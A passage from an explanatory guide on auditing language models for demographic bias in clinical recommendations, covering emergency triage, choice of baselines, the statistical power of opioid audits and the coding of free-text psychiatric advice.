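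Active selection also means that the questions are no longer a random sample, so the formulas earlier in this section do not apply and the auditor has to rely on the interval between the two small models. On the hate speech detector, that interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. It did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating it as a guarantee when the small models differ greatly from the audited one. Repeated training also takes a lot of computing time, which may cost an independent auditor more than the requests it saves. An audit like the invented one needs only a few thousand one-word answers, so running each version of 2,000 vignettes once would probably be cheaper and easier to defend.

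## Emergency decisions: deciding what counts as too much or too little

A gap between two groups can mean too much care for one or too little for the other, depending on the baseline, so different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. The distinction matters in an emergency department because an unnecessary CT scan costs money and exposes the patient to radiation, while missing a necessary one can be fatal.

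### The Mount Sinai audit

In April 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published an audit of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. They gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds, kept the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*). They used two baselines, one derived from physicians and the other from each model's own answers to a control version with no demographic description (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025).

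The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. Some models also escalated care because of a patient's background, particularly by recommending mental health assessments.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller version of the audit, with 500 cases, 23 patient groups and 432,000 answers. This preprint gives detailed effect sizes, which may differ from the published ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Nine models each answered four multiple-choice questions about every version of each case. The table shows which groups differed significantly from the control when the researchers combined the answers from all nine models. The last column gives the average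 distance between a group and the control, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the least and most affected models.

| Question | Higher than the control | Lower than the control | Average shift by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient urgent? | Black, Native American, unhoused, transgender | None reported | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| How much testing? | High-income | Low-income | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Outpatient care, observation, ward or intensive care? | Arab, Middle Eastern, Black, unhoused, transgender | Middle-income, students | 1.0 to 2.4 |
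| Mental health assessment? | Bisexual, gay or lesbian, unhoused, transgender | None reported | 2.2 to 25.0 |

For the groups in the last row, the combined rate of mental health recommendations rose by 2.5 to 32.2 percentage points, while urgent ratings rose by only 1.5 to 1.8 points.

Individual models sometimes showed much larger differences. GPT-4o's mental health score was 73.3% higher for unhoused patients than for the control, while Phi-3.5-mini's was 8.2% lower for Arab patients. These percentages are relative changes in a score and do not translate directly into rates. For example, the preprint reports a score difference of 0.050 in Llama-3.1-70B's triage answers as a 2.7% increase, which implies a control score of about 1.85. That score makes sense only if "not urgent" counted as 1 and "urgent" as 2, in which case the share of patients rated urgent rose by five percentage points,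 from roughly 85% to 90%.

The triage results are the weakest part of the preprint. Each model answered each version only once, and the methods mention no correction for multiple tests, although 23 groups, four questions and nine models make 828 comparisons. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the published patterns survived such a correction. The mental health effects are too large to be explained by chance in either version.

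### Four verdicts on one patient

Omar and colleagues selected cases where at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only when the description included a demographic label. Two physicians reviewed these cases and found no clinical reason for an assessment in any of them. One patient was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. The models switched to recommending an assessment when the description identified the patient as gay or lesbian, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, and also when it identified the patient as heterosexual.

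An auditor could compare the recommendation for the gay patient with any of four baselines:

- Another group. The heterosexual patient also received the recommendation, so this comparison shows little or no difference.
- The model's own unlabelled control. The patient with no stated orientation did not receive it, so the model over-recommends.
- Clinicians or guidelines. The two physicians saw no need for an assessment, so the model over-recommends to both the gay and the heterosexual patient.
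- Population statistics. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, which could justify some increase in referrals across many patients, though it says little about this one.

The back pain case is not fully typical. Across all cases, the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones, so comparing the two groups would have revealed a difference. But an auditor who compared gay patients only with heterosexual ones would have missed the part of the effect that comes from mentioning sexual orientation at all.

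Readers of an audit can easily lose track of the baseline. Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the published study as finding that models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ people "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the figure as six to seven times more often "than other groups", which changes the baseline from clinical need to the model's treatment of other patients. In an invented example, physicians would refer 10% of patients, while a model refers 40% of unlabelled patients and 65% of gay patients. The model refers gay patients 6.5 times as often as physicians would, but only 1.6 times as often as it refers unlabelled patients, because most of the excess affects both groups.

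### Another group, and when equal rates are wrong

The simplest baseline for one group's rate is another group's rate. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used this comparison in an early audit of GPT-4, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They took 19 teaching cases, varied the patient's race and gender, and ran each version 25 times. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging in 34% of its answers for Black patients and 43% for White patients. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show which rate was wrong.

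The comparison also assumes that the two rates should be equal. Zack and colleagues tried to make that true by choosing cases with the same likely diagnoses for everyone. They left out lower abdominal pain, for example, because its possible causes differ between women and men.

For many drugs, equal recommendation rates across patient groups would be dangerous. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause serious birth defects, so doctors avoid it where possible in women who could become pregnant. A model that recommended it equally often to 25-year-old men and women with the same seizures would pass a test for equal rates, even though its recommendations were medically unsound. Doctors also avoid ACE inhibitors, a common treatment for high blood pressure, during pregnancy, and they rarely give aspirin to children with a fever because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.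 In these cases, an auditor should check that the model's recommendation changes with the patient's sex, age or pregnancy status.

Social attributes are harder to classify. Income has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a scan, so the imaging gap in the Mount Sinai audit is difficult to defend. The preprint treats more frequent hospital admission of unhoused patients as a bias, but a doctor might reasonably admit someone who has nowhere to recover and no easy way to return if they get worse. Equal rates are therefore a sensible baseline only when the attribute should make no difference to the decision in that vignette, and a clinician has to judge that before the audit begins.

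### The model's own answer without a label

A control group of patients with no income label can show which label changed the model's recommendations. If a model recommends a scan for 50% of unlabelled patients, 60% of patients labelled rich and 49% of patients labelled poor, most of the gap comes from extra scans for the rich.

Levartovsky and colleagues used this baseline in their gastroenterology audit, which collected 136,000 answers from ten models. The models decided whether each patient had a functional bowel disease (one without visible damage to the gut) and whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral. Mental health referrals varied most. Compared with the unlabelled control, the odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.44 times for Black transgender men, 1.49 times for low-income patients and 1.48 times for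 unemployed patients. Unhoused patients of every race also had higher odds.

The pattern resembles the one in the emergency audit, but it is not a fully independent confirmation because the two teams shared three researchers and used similar methods. The results also do not show whether the extra referrals were excessive. Psychological therapy is an accepted treatment for some functional bowel disorders, so the models may have referred too few unlabelled patients rather than too many poor ones. Two senior gastroenterologists checked the cases, but the audit compared the models' answers with the control, not with what those physicians would have recommended.

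Another weakness of the control is that it has no demographic description, so a difference from it combines the effect of belonging to a group with the effect of mentioning the subject. For example, doctors rarely record the sexual orientation of a patient with back pain, so a model may treat the word "heterosexual" as relevant just because it is there. Auditors can separate the two effects by adding labels for the majority group, as Omar and colleagues did with "heterosexual", or an irrelevant detail of similar length.

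An unlabelled patient is not necessarily a neutral control, because the model may respond as if the patient belonged to whichever group is most common in similar text. The auditor would then be comparing labelled patients with another group without knowing which one.

### Physicians and guidelines

Comparing a model with clinicians can reveal errors that affect every group. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a heart case that other researchers had given to cardiologists, and asked it to rate the importance of two tests from 1 to 10. GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of 200 answers for a man and 58% of 200 for a woman. The model under-recommended the test to the woman compared with the man. But it was much less likely than the cardiologists to recommend either test, so it under-recommended testing to both patients compared with the cardiologists. Raising the woman's rate to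 the man's would have removed the gap but still left both patients with less testing than the cardiologists advised.

Whether models do too much or too little depends on the decision and the model. Healio (2024) reported on an emergency department study in which ChatGPT was more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models made unnecessary escalations of care more often than physicians did, and several recommended self-care too rarely. The researchers counted unnecessary escalations separately from harmful advice, which is useful because a single accuracy score would combine the two.

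A model can also recommend a particular drug less often than specialists do. In a study described by Vanderbilt University (2025), GPT-4 and 31 endocrinologists chose diabetes treatments for invented patients with no clear best option. The endocrinologists chose metformin 31% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 12% of the time. When the researchers changed the prompt to encourage metformin, GPT-4's rate rose to 25%, which closed about two thirds of the gap.

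The ASCO Post reports that physicians in a study of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, often departed from guidelines for advanced disease. The guidelines recommended drugs that act throughout the body, but physicians chose more treatments aimed at the tumour when the patient's liver still worked well. If an auditor used these physicians as the standard, a model that followed the guidelines exactly would appear to recommend too few of those treatments. According to ecancer, closer agreement between the models and actual treatment was associated with worse survival in advanced disease. This suggests that the physicians had good reasons to depart from the models' advice, but patients with healthier livers might have lived longer under any treatment.

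One option is to judge recommendations by their expected results. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) scored choices of preventive services by the years of life they would add. With the paper's most selective prompt, the models typically did slightly better than physicians in long visits and slightly worse in short ones. This approach avoids assuming that clinicians or guidelines are always right, but it requires reliable estimates of benefit, which many emergency decisions lack.

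### Real prescriptions and the question of overprescribing

Hospital records let an auditor compare a model's prescriptions with those of doctors. *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* (Zhao, Fan et al., 2025) did this with MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each model chose from 151 drugs for each hospital stay. The doctors had prescribed about 23 on average.

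| Model | Drugs recommended per stay |
|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4 | 85.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 149.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 150.9 |

GPT-4 recommended 82% of the drugs that doctors had prescribed, but more than three quarters of the drugs it recommended were ones the doctors had not prescribed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the models overprescribe, which risks side effects, drug interactions and higher costs.

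That conclusion is right relative to the hospital's prescriptions, but the size of the excess probably depends on how the researchers asked. Llama-3 recommended practically every drug on the list to every patient, which looks more like a habit of answering "yes" than clinical judgement. Zhao and colleagues' later training data contained a separate yes-or-no question about each drug. If they questioned the untrained models in the same way, the models never had to consider the whole list, and a small tendency to agree would have added up over 151 questions. A request to write one complete prescription might produce a much shorter list. The models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems in use at the end of 2026.

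Zhao and colleagues then trained Llama-2 on prescriptions from the same database, and it recommended 23.7 drugs per stay. This shows that training can correct the number, but not that the new prescriptions are good, because the model had learned to imitate the baseline. They acknowledge that real prescriptions contain errors and biases. If a hospital's doctors gave one group too little pain relief, a model that copied them would pass this kind of test, while a model that treated both groups properly would appear to overprescribe.

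### Population statistics

The fourth baseline is how common a disease is in each group. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent patients with each of 18 diagnoses, 1,000 times per diagnosis, and compared their race and gender with US figures. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among women and people of African ancestry. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 cases and a Black woman in 810. It also exaggerated other real differences. Among the multiple sclerosis patients whose gender it stated, 96% were women.

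Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 36,000 invented patients. They subtracted the true US share of each group from the model's share. The median excess of Black patients across the 18 conditions was 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 conditions for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. The comparison gives no sign that reasoning solved the problem, but it is rough because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used somewhat different prompts.

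These results do not necessarily mean that the models would misjudge real patients. A prompt requesting a patient with multiple sclerosis leaves unclear whether the patient should be typical or chosen at random. Most people with the disease are women, so a model that always described the most typical patient would describe a woman every time, even if it could also state the correct proportion. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct diagnosis higher for groups in which the disease is more common, so a skew in invented patients does not reliably predict a skew in diagnosis.

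The appropriate statistics also vary by country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared patients invented by three Chinese models with China's national figures. Ethnic minorities account for 10.3% of people with high blood pressure in China, but they made up 20.2% of Qwen's invented patients with the condition, 1.5% of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's. People with little education account for 45.5% of diabetes patients in China, but made up 84.1% of Ernie's invented diabetes patients and 14.9% of Qwen's. Averaging the three models' results would hide the fact that some overstate a group's share while others understate it.

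Population statistics are most useful for judging invented patients or estimates of risk, and are a poor guide to treatment. When Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o about 40 of its mental health recommendations, it often justified them on the grounds that LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people are more vulnerable to mental illness. That is true on average, but it does not mean that a person with a strained back clinically needs a mental health assessment. GPT-4o withdrew 24 of the 40 recommendations, although a model may withdraw an answer simply because someone questioned it.

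### Clear-cut cases hide differences

Even with a good baseline, an audit can miss a bias if its cases are too easy. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, using 15 pairs of invented emergency calls. Eleven models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from OMEGA (no officer needed) to ECHO (an immediate danger that requires specialised staff). In some pairs, one call included a sign of Muslim identity or described a suspect as a Black man, and the other had no such detail. In the gender pairs, one call involved a man and the other a woman. Each model classified every call 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which produced 19,800 classifications in total.

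Six pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The models rated these calls DELTA, the second-highest level, almost regardless of the people involved. Ignoring direction, the average difference between versions was 0.015 levels. In the nine pairs with a less obvious threat, such as an abandoned bag or a man loitering near a monument, the average was 0.207 levels. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from these nine pairs, so an audit that tested only violence in progress would have missed them.

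Statisticians call this a ceiling effect when answers pile up at the top of a scale. Here they piled up one level below the top, but the result was the same. Bias is hard to see in such cases because the same odds ratio changes a rate less when the rate is already near 100%. A ratio that raises a rate from 50% to 62% raises one from 98% to only 98.8%, a difference most audits could not detect.

Among the ambiguous calls, signs of Muslim identity raised the priority of the abandoned bag by an average of 0.385 levels in English, but lowered the priority of the loitering man by 0.233. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the loitering call by 1.667 levels. A simple average over the two scenarios would have cancelled much of this, so the direction of an effect needs to be examined separately. The sample of scenarios is small, and the significance test treats 330 combinations of scenario, model and language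 as independent, so the exact contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

Ceiling effects probably influenced the Mount Sinai preprint's results too. If a model rates about 85% of unlabelled emergency patients as urgent, a label can raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points. The rate for mental health assessment has far more room to rise, because few people with chest pain or a fever need one. Part of the difference between the two questions may therefore come from their starting rates rather than from a special sensitivity to mental health.

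Other medical answers are so uniform that they leave almost no room for differences between groups. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* found that more than 99.9% of 9,600 nursing plans by GPT-4 included emotional support. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, ChatGPT-4 recommended antidepressants in every answer about a patient with depression, compared with 59% to 95% for other models and professionals. Llama-3, which recommended nearly all 151 drugs to everyone in the hospital study, would pass any test of equal rates between groups.

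Scores on a finer scale sometimes differ between groups even when the categories are the same. In Zack and colleagues' heart case, GPT-4 placed angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, in the middle category of importance for every man and woman. But the underlying scores averaged 5.29 for men and 5.02 for women, a statistically significant difference.

Auditors can also run the unlabelled cases first, identify those with mixed answers, and concentrate the budget on them. This makes a bias easier to find but overstates its average effect in real use, where many cases are clear. DELTA calls make up 46% of real calls under the dispatch system that Guey and colleagues used, so an estimate for a working dispatch centre must weight clear and ambiguous calls by how often they occur. Clear calls also need their own baseline. Guey and colleagues designed the office hostage call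 as an ECHO event, but the models rated it DELTA whether or not the hostage-taker appeared to be Muslim. The models treated the two versions equally but gave both too low a priority by the designers' standard.

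## Opioids for pain: two audits that disagree

Opioids such as oxycodone relieve severe pain, but they can also cause addiction and fatal overdoses, so a model can harm patients by recommending opioids too often or too rarely. Two teams have tested whether language models recommend opioids equally to different groups. One reported no difference by race or sex, while the other reported that models recommended more opioids for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients. These results conflict much less than they appear to, because the first audit could detect only large gaps and the second found mostly small ones.

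### The two designs

Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache or musculoskeletal pain from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They removed every reference to race and sex, then made 12 versions of each case, as Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes. GPT-4 and Gemini each rated the pain in all 480 versions and wrote a full treatment plan. The researchers compared which opioids the plans named, at what doses and how early in the treatment.

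Neither race nor sex had a significant effect. The odds of a strong opioid were 2.05 times as high with Gemini as with GPT-4 (95% interval 1.59 to 2.66), even though GPT-4 most often rated pain as severe and Gemini most often rated it as moderate.

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, similar in design to the emergency audit by several of the same researchers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients, and two physicians checked them. The published total of 3.4 million answers is the product of 1,000 cases, 34 versions of each case, ten models and ten questions. Only one of the ten questions was about which treatment the patient should get.

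| | Smaller audit (2024) | Larger audit (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 from hospital records | 1,000 written by a model |
| Versions of each case | 12: six racial or ethnic groups, two sexes | 34: an unlabelled control and 33 descriptions, including race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity |
| Models | 2 | 10 |
| Form of the answer | Pain rating and full treatment plan | One of eight levels, from no medication to high-dose opioids |
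| Answers behind each group's opioid rate | 80 per model for a racial group, 240 for a sex | 5,000 for cancer cases and 5,000 for other cases |

### What the smaller audit could have detected

Each racial group in the smaller audit had 80 answers per model, from 40 cases in a male and a female version. If a model recommends some treatment about half the time, the smallest gap between two groups that an unpaired test can detect with 80% power is

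2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) = 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

The same formula gives very different limits for the other comparisons in the study:

| Comparison | Answers on each side | Smallest detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Gemini | 480 | 9 |
| Men and women, one model | 240 | 13 |
| Two racial groups, both models combined | 160 | 16 |
| Two racial groups, one model | 80 | 22 |

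This partly explains why the researchers found a difference between the models but none between patients. At these rates, an odds ratio of 2.05 means a gap of roughly 17 percentage points, which 480 answers from each model are easily enough to detect. A racial gap of the same size would probably have gone undetected in either model alone.

The calculation treats all answers as independent. Young and colleagues appear to have done the same, since their interval for strong opioids is about as wide as it would be with 480 independent answers from each model. A paired analysis could have detected a smaller gap, because every racial group appeared in the same 40 cases. For example, if changing the patient's race altered the answer in 20% of pairs, a McNemar test could have detected a gap of about 14 points.

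Real biases can easily be smaller than these limits. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. If a model reproduced that 11-point gap, the smaller audit would have had a 68% chance of detecting it, but only a 29% chance of detecting an equally large gap between two racial groups.

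Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. Even if GPT-4 had recommended an opioid to exactly half of the Black patients and half of the White patients, the 95% interval for the gap would have extended more than 15 percentage points in each direction. The 90% interval, which an equivalence test uses, would have extended 13 points, so an unpaired analysis could not have shown equivalence within 10 points even with identical rates. Young and colleagues nevertheless concluded that language models do not favour one group over another, and Mass General Brigham called the results reassuring. The data support the narrower claim that these two models probably had no very large racial gap on these 40 cases.

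### How large the gaps in the larger audit were

In the cases without cancer, the ten models together recommended opioids for 37.7% of unlabelled patients, who served as the control. Rates for the labelled groups ranged from 35.7% for middle-income patients to 41.0% for Black unhoused patients. In the cancer cases, the control rate was 79.5%, and the groups ranged from 77.2% for non-binary patients to 84.8% for Black unhoused patients. The largest differences from the control were 3.3 points without cancer and 5.3 points with it. The abstract mentions rates above 90% for some marginalised groups, but these must come from individual models or narrower breakdowns, because no group reached 85% with all ten models combined.

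The smaller audit was very unlikely to detect gaps of this size. With 80 answers per group, a true gap of 3.3 points would produce a significant result about 7% of the time, only slightly more often than if there were no gap. An unpaired test would need about 3,500 answers per group to detect that gap with 80% power.

The odds ratios in the larger audit make the gaps look bigger than they are. The table shows three of these ratios, the rate a reader might infer by applying each one to the control rate of 37.7%, and the actual rate.

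| Group, cases without cancer | Odds ratio | Rate a reader might infer | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.73 | 51% | 41.0% |
| Low-income | 0.78 | 32% | 36.2% |
| Middle-income | 0.72 | 30% | 35.7% |

The odds ratios are correct, but they are further from 1 than the overall rates imply because, as in the worked audit, they come from a regression that compares versions of the same case.

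Race alone seems to have made very little difference. Every group that Omar and colleagues single out in their opioid results also has a label for housing, income, sexual orientation or gender identity. The odds ratio was 1.73 for Black unhoused patients and 1.61 for White unhoused patients. It was 1.31 for Black gay and lesbian patients and 1.21 for White gay and lesbian patients. If these ratios convert to rates the way those in the table do, being Black instead of White added about half a percentage point to the rate. This is weak evidence that the models "consistently recommend significantly more opioids to Black individuals", at least if "significantly" suggests a large effect.

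Housing mattered more, but the smaller audit did not test it, so the two audits overlap only on race. There, the larger audit suggests a gap about one-fortieth the size of the smallest gap the smaller one could detect in a single model. Both results are consistent with a racial effect of half a point or with no effect.

### Why 3.4 million answers are less evidence than they seem

With so many answers, very small differences become statistically significant. Omar and colleagues combined ratings of addiction risk, drug-seeking risk and expected failure to follow the treatment plan into one risk score. On this scale of roughly ten points, the models rated Black gay and lesbian patients 0.042 points higher than the control (corrected p = 0.009) and Black men 0.068 points higher. No clinician could notice such a difference, yet the abstract lists Black and LGBTQIA+ patients among the groups the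 models labelled high risk.

The score for unhoused patients, however, was 4.27, compared with 2.84 for the control. Nearly two thirds of that difference came from predictions that they would not follow the treatment plan. The models gave Black transgender women the lowest drug-seeking score of any group, below the control, so they did not consistently rate marginalised patients as riskier.

Statistical significance and practical equivalence can both hold for the same data. With a margin of 10 percentage points, every group in the larger audit would probably count as equivalent to the control in its average opioid rate, even though several differences are highly significant. But a gap of 3.3 points, which would hardly matter to one patient, would mean 33,000 extra opioid recommendations per million patients.

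The number of answers is also a poor measure of how varied the patients are. Asking ten questions instead of one multiplied the total by ten but added no answers about opioids. Adding more patient descriptions increased it again but added no new injuries or illnesses. Each half of the audit uses 500 cases, all written by one model in batches of 20 from the same instructions. If Claude has a narrow idea of what a patient with a kidney stone looks like, the other nine hundred or so cases will not correct it. Four hundred real cases from several hospitals might reveal more about actual patients than another million answers about these cases.

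### Other differences between the audits

Sample size and the choice of groups explain most of the disagreement, but the audits also used different kinds of text, which could change a model's behaviour. A model may give a label such as "Black" less weight in a real hospital record, where it is one detail among many, than in a short invented case, where it stands out. Neither team gave the same models both kinds of text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

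The form of the answer also matters. A full treatment plan can start with a mild painkiller and mention an opioid in case it fails. In the smaller audit, 55.4% of cases received tramadol, a weak opioid, and 33.2% received oxycodone. If most plans mention some opioid, a bias could show up mainly in the dose or the order of treatments. When the model must pick one of eight levels, it has to decide between an opioid and something milder, which may reveal a slight preference that wouldn't be visible in a long plan.

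A model's pain rating may not reflect its own assessment if the case states the patient's pain score, because the model can copy that number. Omar and colleagues found almost identical pain scores across groups and concluded that the opioid gaps did not come from differences in how the models perceived pain, but every case they used stated the patient's score. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, four models returned the stated score in 61% to 100% of answers. The researchers therefore replaced the scores with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or lying still.

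A third study, *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024), compared GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with human trainees and found a result that sample size cannot easily explain. According to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024), the models and the trainees all underestimated Black patients' pain relative to White patients' pain. Gemini Pro also endorsed 24% of a set of false beliefs about race, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Young and colleagues tested the same model families. Both findings can be true, because a model could rate one patient's pain slightly lower and still prescribe the same drug, but together they make it harder to call either model unbiased about pain.

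### Later audits

The most thorough later audit of pain treatment is *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, from November 2026. Its main test used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set of pain vignettes written by a clinical expert, and 17 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, identified by either an explicit label or a first name. The researchers compared each patient with a White man in the same case and treated the case as the independent unit.

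Across the whole study, which included six more cases and seven more configurations, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Correcting within each configuration instead left six significant results. All six favoured Black patients, whose pain was rated higher or who were offered an opioid more often.

Unlike the 2024 audit, this one reported how large a difference it could rule out. Every difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise. Of 238 comparisons of how often a model offered an opioid, 229 were equivalent within 10 percentage points, but only 170 within 5. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left little room for a higher rate in any other group. A large racial gap in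 these models is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed one the size that Omar and colleagues found, and it did not test housing or income.

It also shows how one careless choice of name could have made a model look biased. On the six other cases, when names signalled identity, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. Comparing the other groups only with the second name, Todd Walsh, reduced the average difference from 0.13 points to 0.01.

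Answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White male patients, the share recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a different kind of test. The study used questions designed to provoke bias in GPT-4o. One question described pain as a natural part of ageing and asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists. Human graders found bias in 33% of the answers. This shows that biased questions can draw out biased answers, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would treat two similar patients differently.

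### Whether more opioids are a harm or a benefit

Doctors in the United States have long undertreated Black patients' pain, and Deb and Rodman note that they do so across settings and types of pain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non‐Pharmacologic Pain Management* (2026), a study of older cancer survivors, found that Black and Asian or Pacific Islander patients received less pain treatment than White patients, and that minority patients who got opioids received lower average daily doses. A model that recommends slightly more opioids for Black patients therefore reverses the pattern seen in doctors' treatment.

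That does not make the extra recommendations good, because a group's undertreatment does not help decide whether a particular patient with a sprained ankle needs an opioid. The human studies also mostly compare minority patients with White patients, whose treatment may be wrong too. If doctors prescribe too little to Black patients because they underestimate these patients' pain, a model that gave everyone the same sound advice would already help.

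Whether the label helps or harms depends on which patients it affects. In the cancer cases, the models recommended anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen for 19.4% of unlabelled patients and 14.5% of Black unhoused patients. Among 100 such patients, the label would move about five from a milder drug to an opioid. If those five have severe pain from cancer in their bones, the change probably helps them. If ibuprofen would have been enough, it exposes them to a needless risk of addiction and overdose.

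Omar and colleagues suggest that the models overprescribe in general, since 80% of the unlabelled cancer patients received opioids, while studies find that 46% to 49% of newly diagnosed patients get them within two years. Those studies are a poor baseline because they include cancer patients with little or no pain, whereas every patient in the audit had acute pain, with an average score above 6 out of 10.

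The Q-Pain cases come closer to answering the question because the expert who wrote them also supplied the preferred treatment, a low-dose opioid in all 50 cases. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to about 94% of Black patients and 84% of White men. Measured against the expert's answers, the model under-recommends opioids to both groups, and more so to White men, although it over-recommends them to Black patients relative to White men. The researchers caution that the expert's answer is not a standard of care, and the cases cannot show whether a model would refuse an opioid when it should, because refusing was never the preferred answer.

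An auditor could settle more of this by removing the label from the cases where it changed the recommendation and asking clinicians which treatment they would choose. The clinicians could use an existing standard, such as the US public health agency's guideline (CDC, 2022), which covers acute pain. Their choices would show which patients gained needed relief and which gained only risk.

Omar and colleagues propose that the models prescribe fewer opioids to low-income patients because they associate low income with misuse, and more to homeless patients because they associate homelessness with past opioid use. But middle-income patients received even fewer opioids than low-income ones, which an association between low income and misuse does not predict. The models' answers alone cannot confirm either association. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) also studied opioid recommendations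 across demographic groups, and argue in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* that fair clinical models depend on understanding how training data shape behaviour.

An extra opioid prescription could also become harmful if follow-up care is inadequate. Omar and colleagues report that unhoused patients received more opioids and higher risk scores without a matching increase in monitoring, while unemployed patients received the most monitoring. However, their monitoring score is the average of the number of treatment days, the number of follow-up visits and a monitoring level from 1 to 5. In the cases without cancer, nearly all of the increase in this score for unemployed patients came from treatment that lasted 0.84 days longer. The models barely increased supervision of these patients, and whether the longer treatment helped them depends on the drug and whether they still needed it.

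## Psychiatric drugs: turning free-text advice into counts

In Omar and colleagues' opioid audit, each model had to pick one of eight treatment levels, so a program could read the answers directly. People who ask a chatbot about treatment usually get several paragraphs that mention a dozen options, including some the model advises against. To study that kind of advice, an auditor first has to decide which options each answer recommends. Mistakes here can hide a difference between groups or create a false one.

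Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, audited psychiatric advice from 41 models. They wrote 19 vignettes. Seventeen describe conditions such as depression or binge-eating disorder, and two describe people who probably need no treatment, one recently widowed and one stressed by a new job. To test whether the advice depends on who is asking, they wrote each vignette in three versions, in which a clinician describes a patient, a caregiver describes a relative, or the patient writes in the first person.

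Each version was paired with each of five questions. The open question asked what the model would recommend, and the other four asked separately whether it would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. Running every combination three times gave 19 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 41 = 35,055 answers. Only five of the models had a fixed, dated version, a problem discussed in the section on changing models.

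In a second part of the audit, 29 of the models rated every option on four prepared lists, including one of 139 drugs, for the same cases. The scale ran from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent). Because experts often disagree about psychiatric treatment, Flathers and colleagues did not define correct answers, so their audit cannot show which kind of user gets better advice. The ratings do provide a baseline for checking whether a model leaves out a drug that it rates highly for the same person.

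### From one answer to a count

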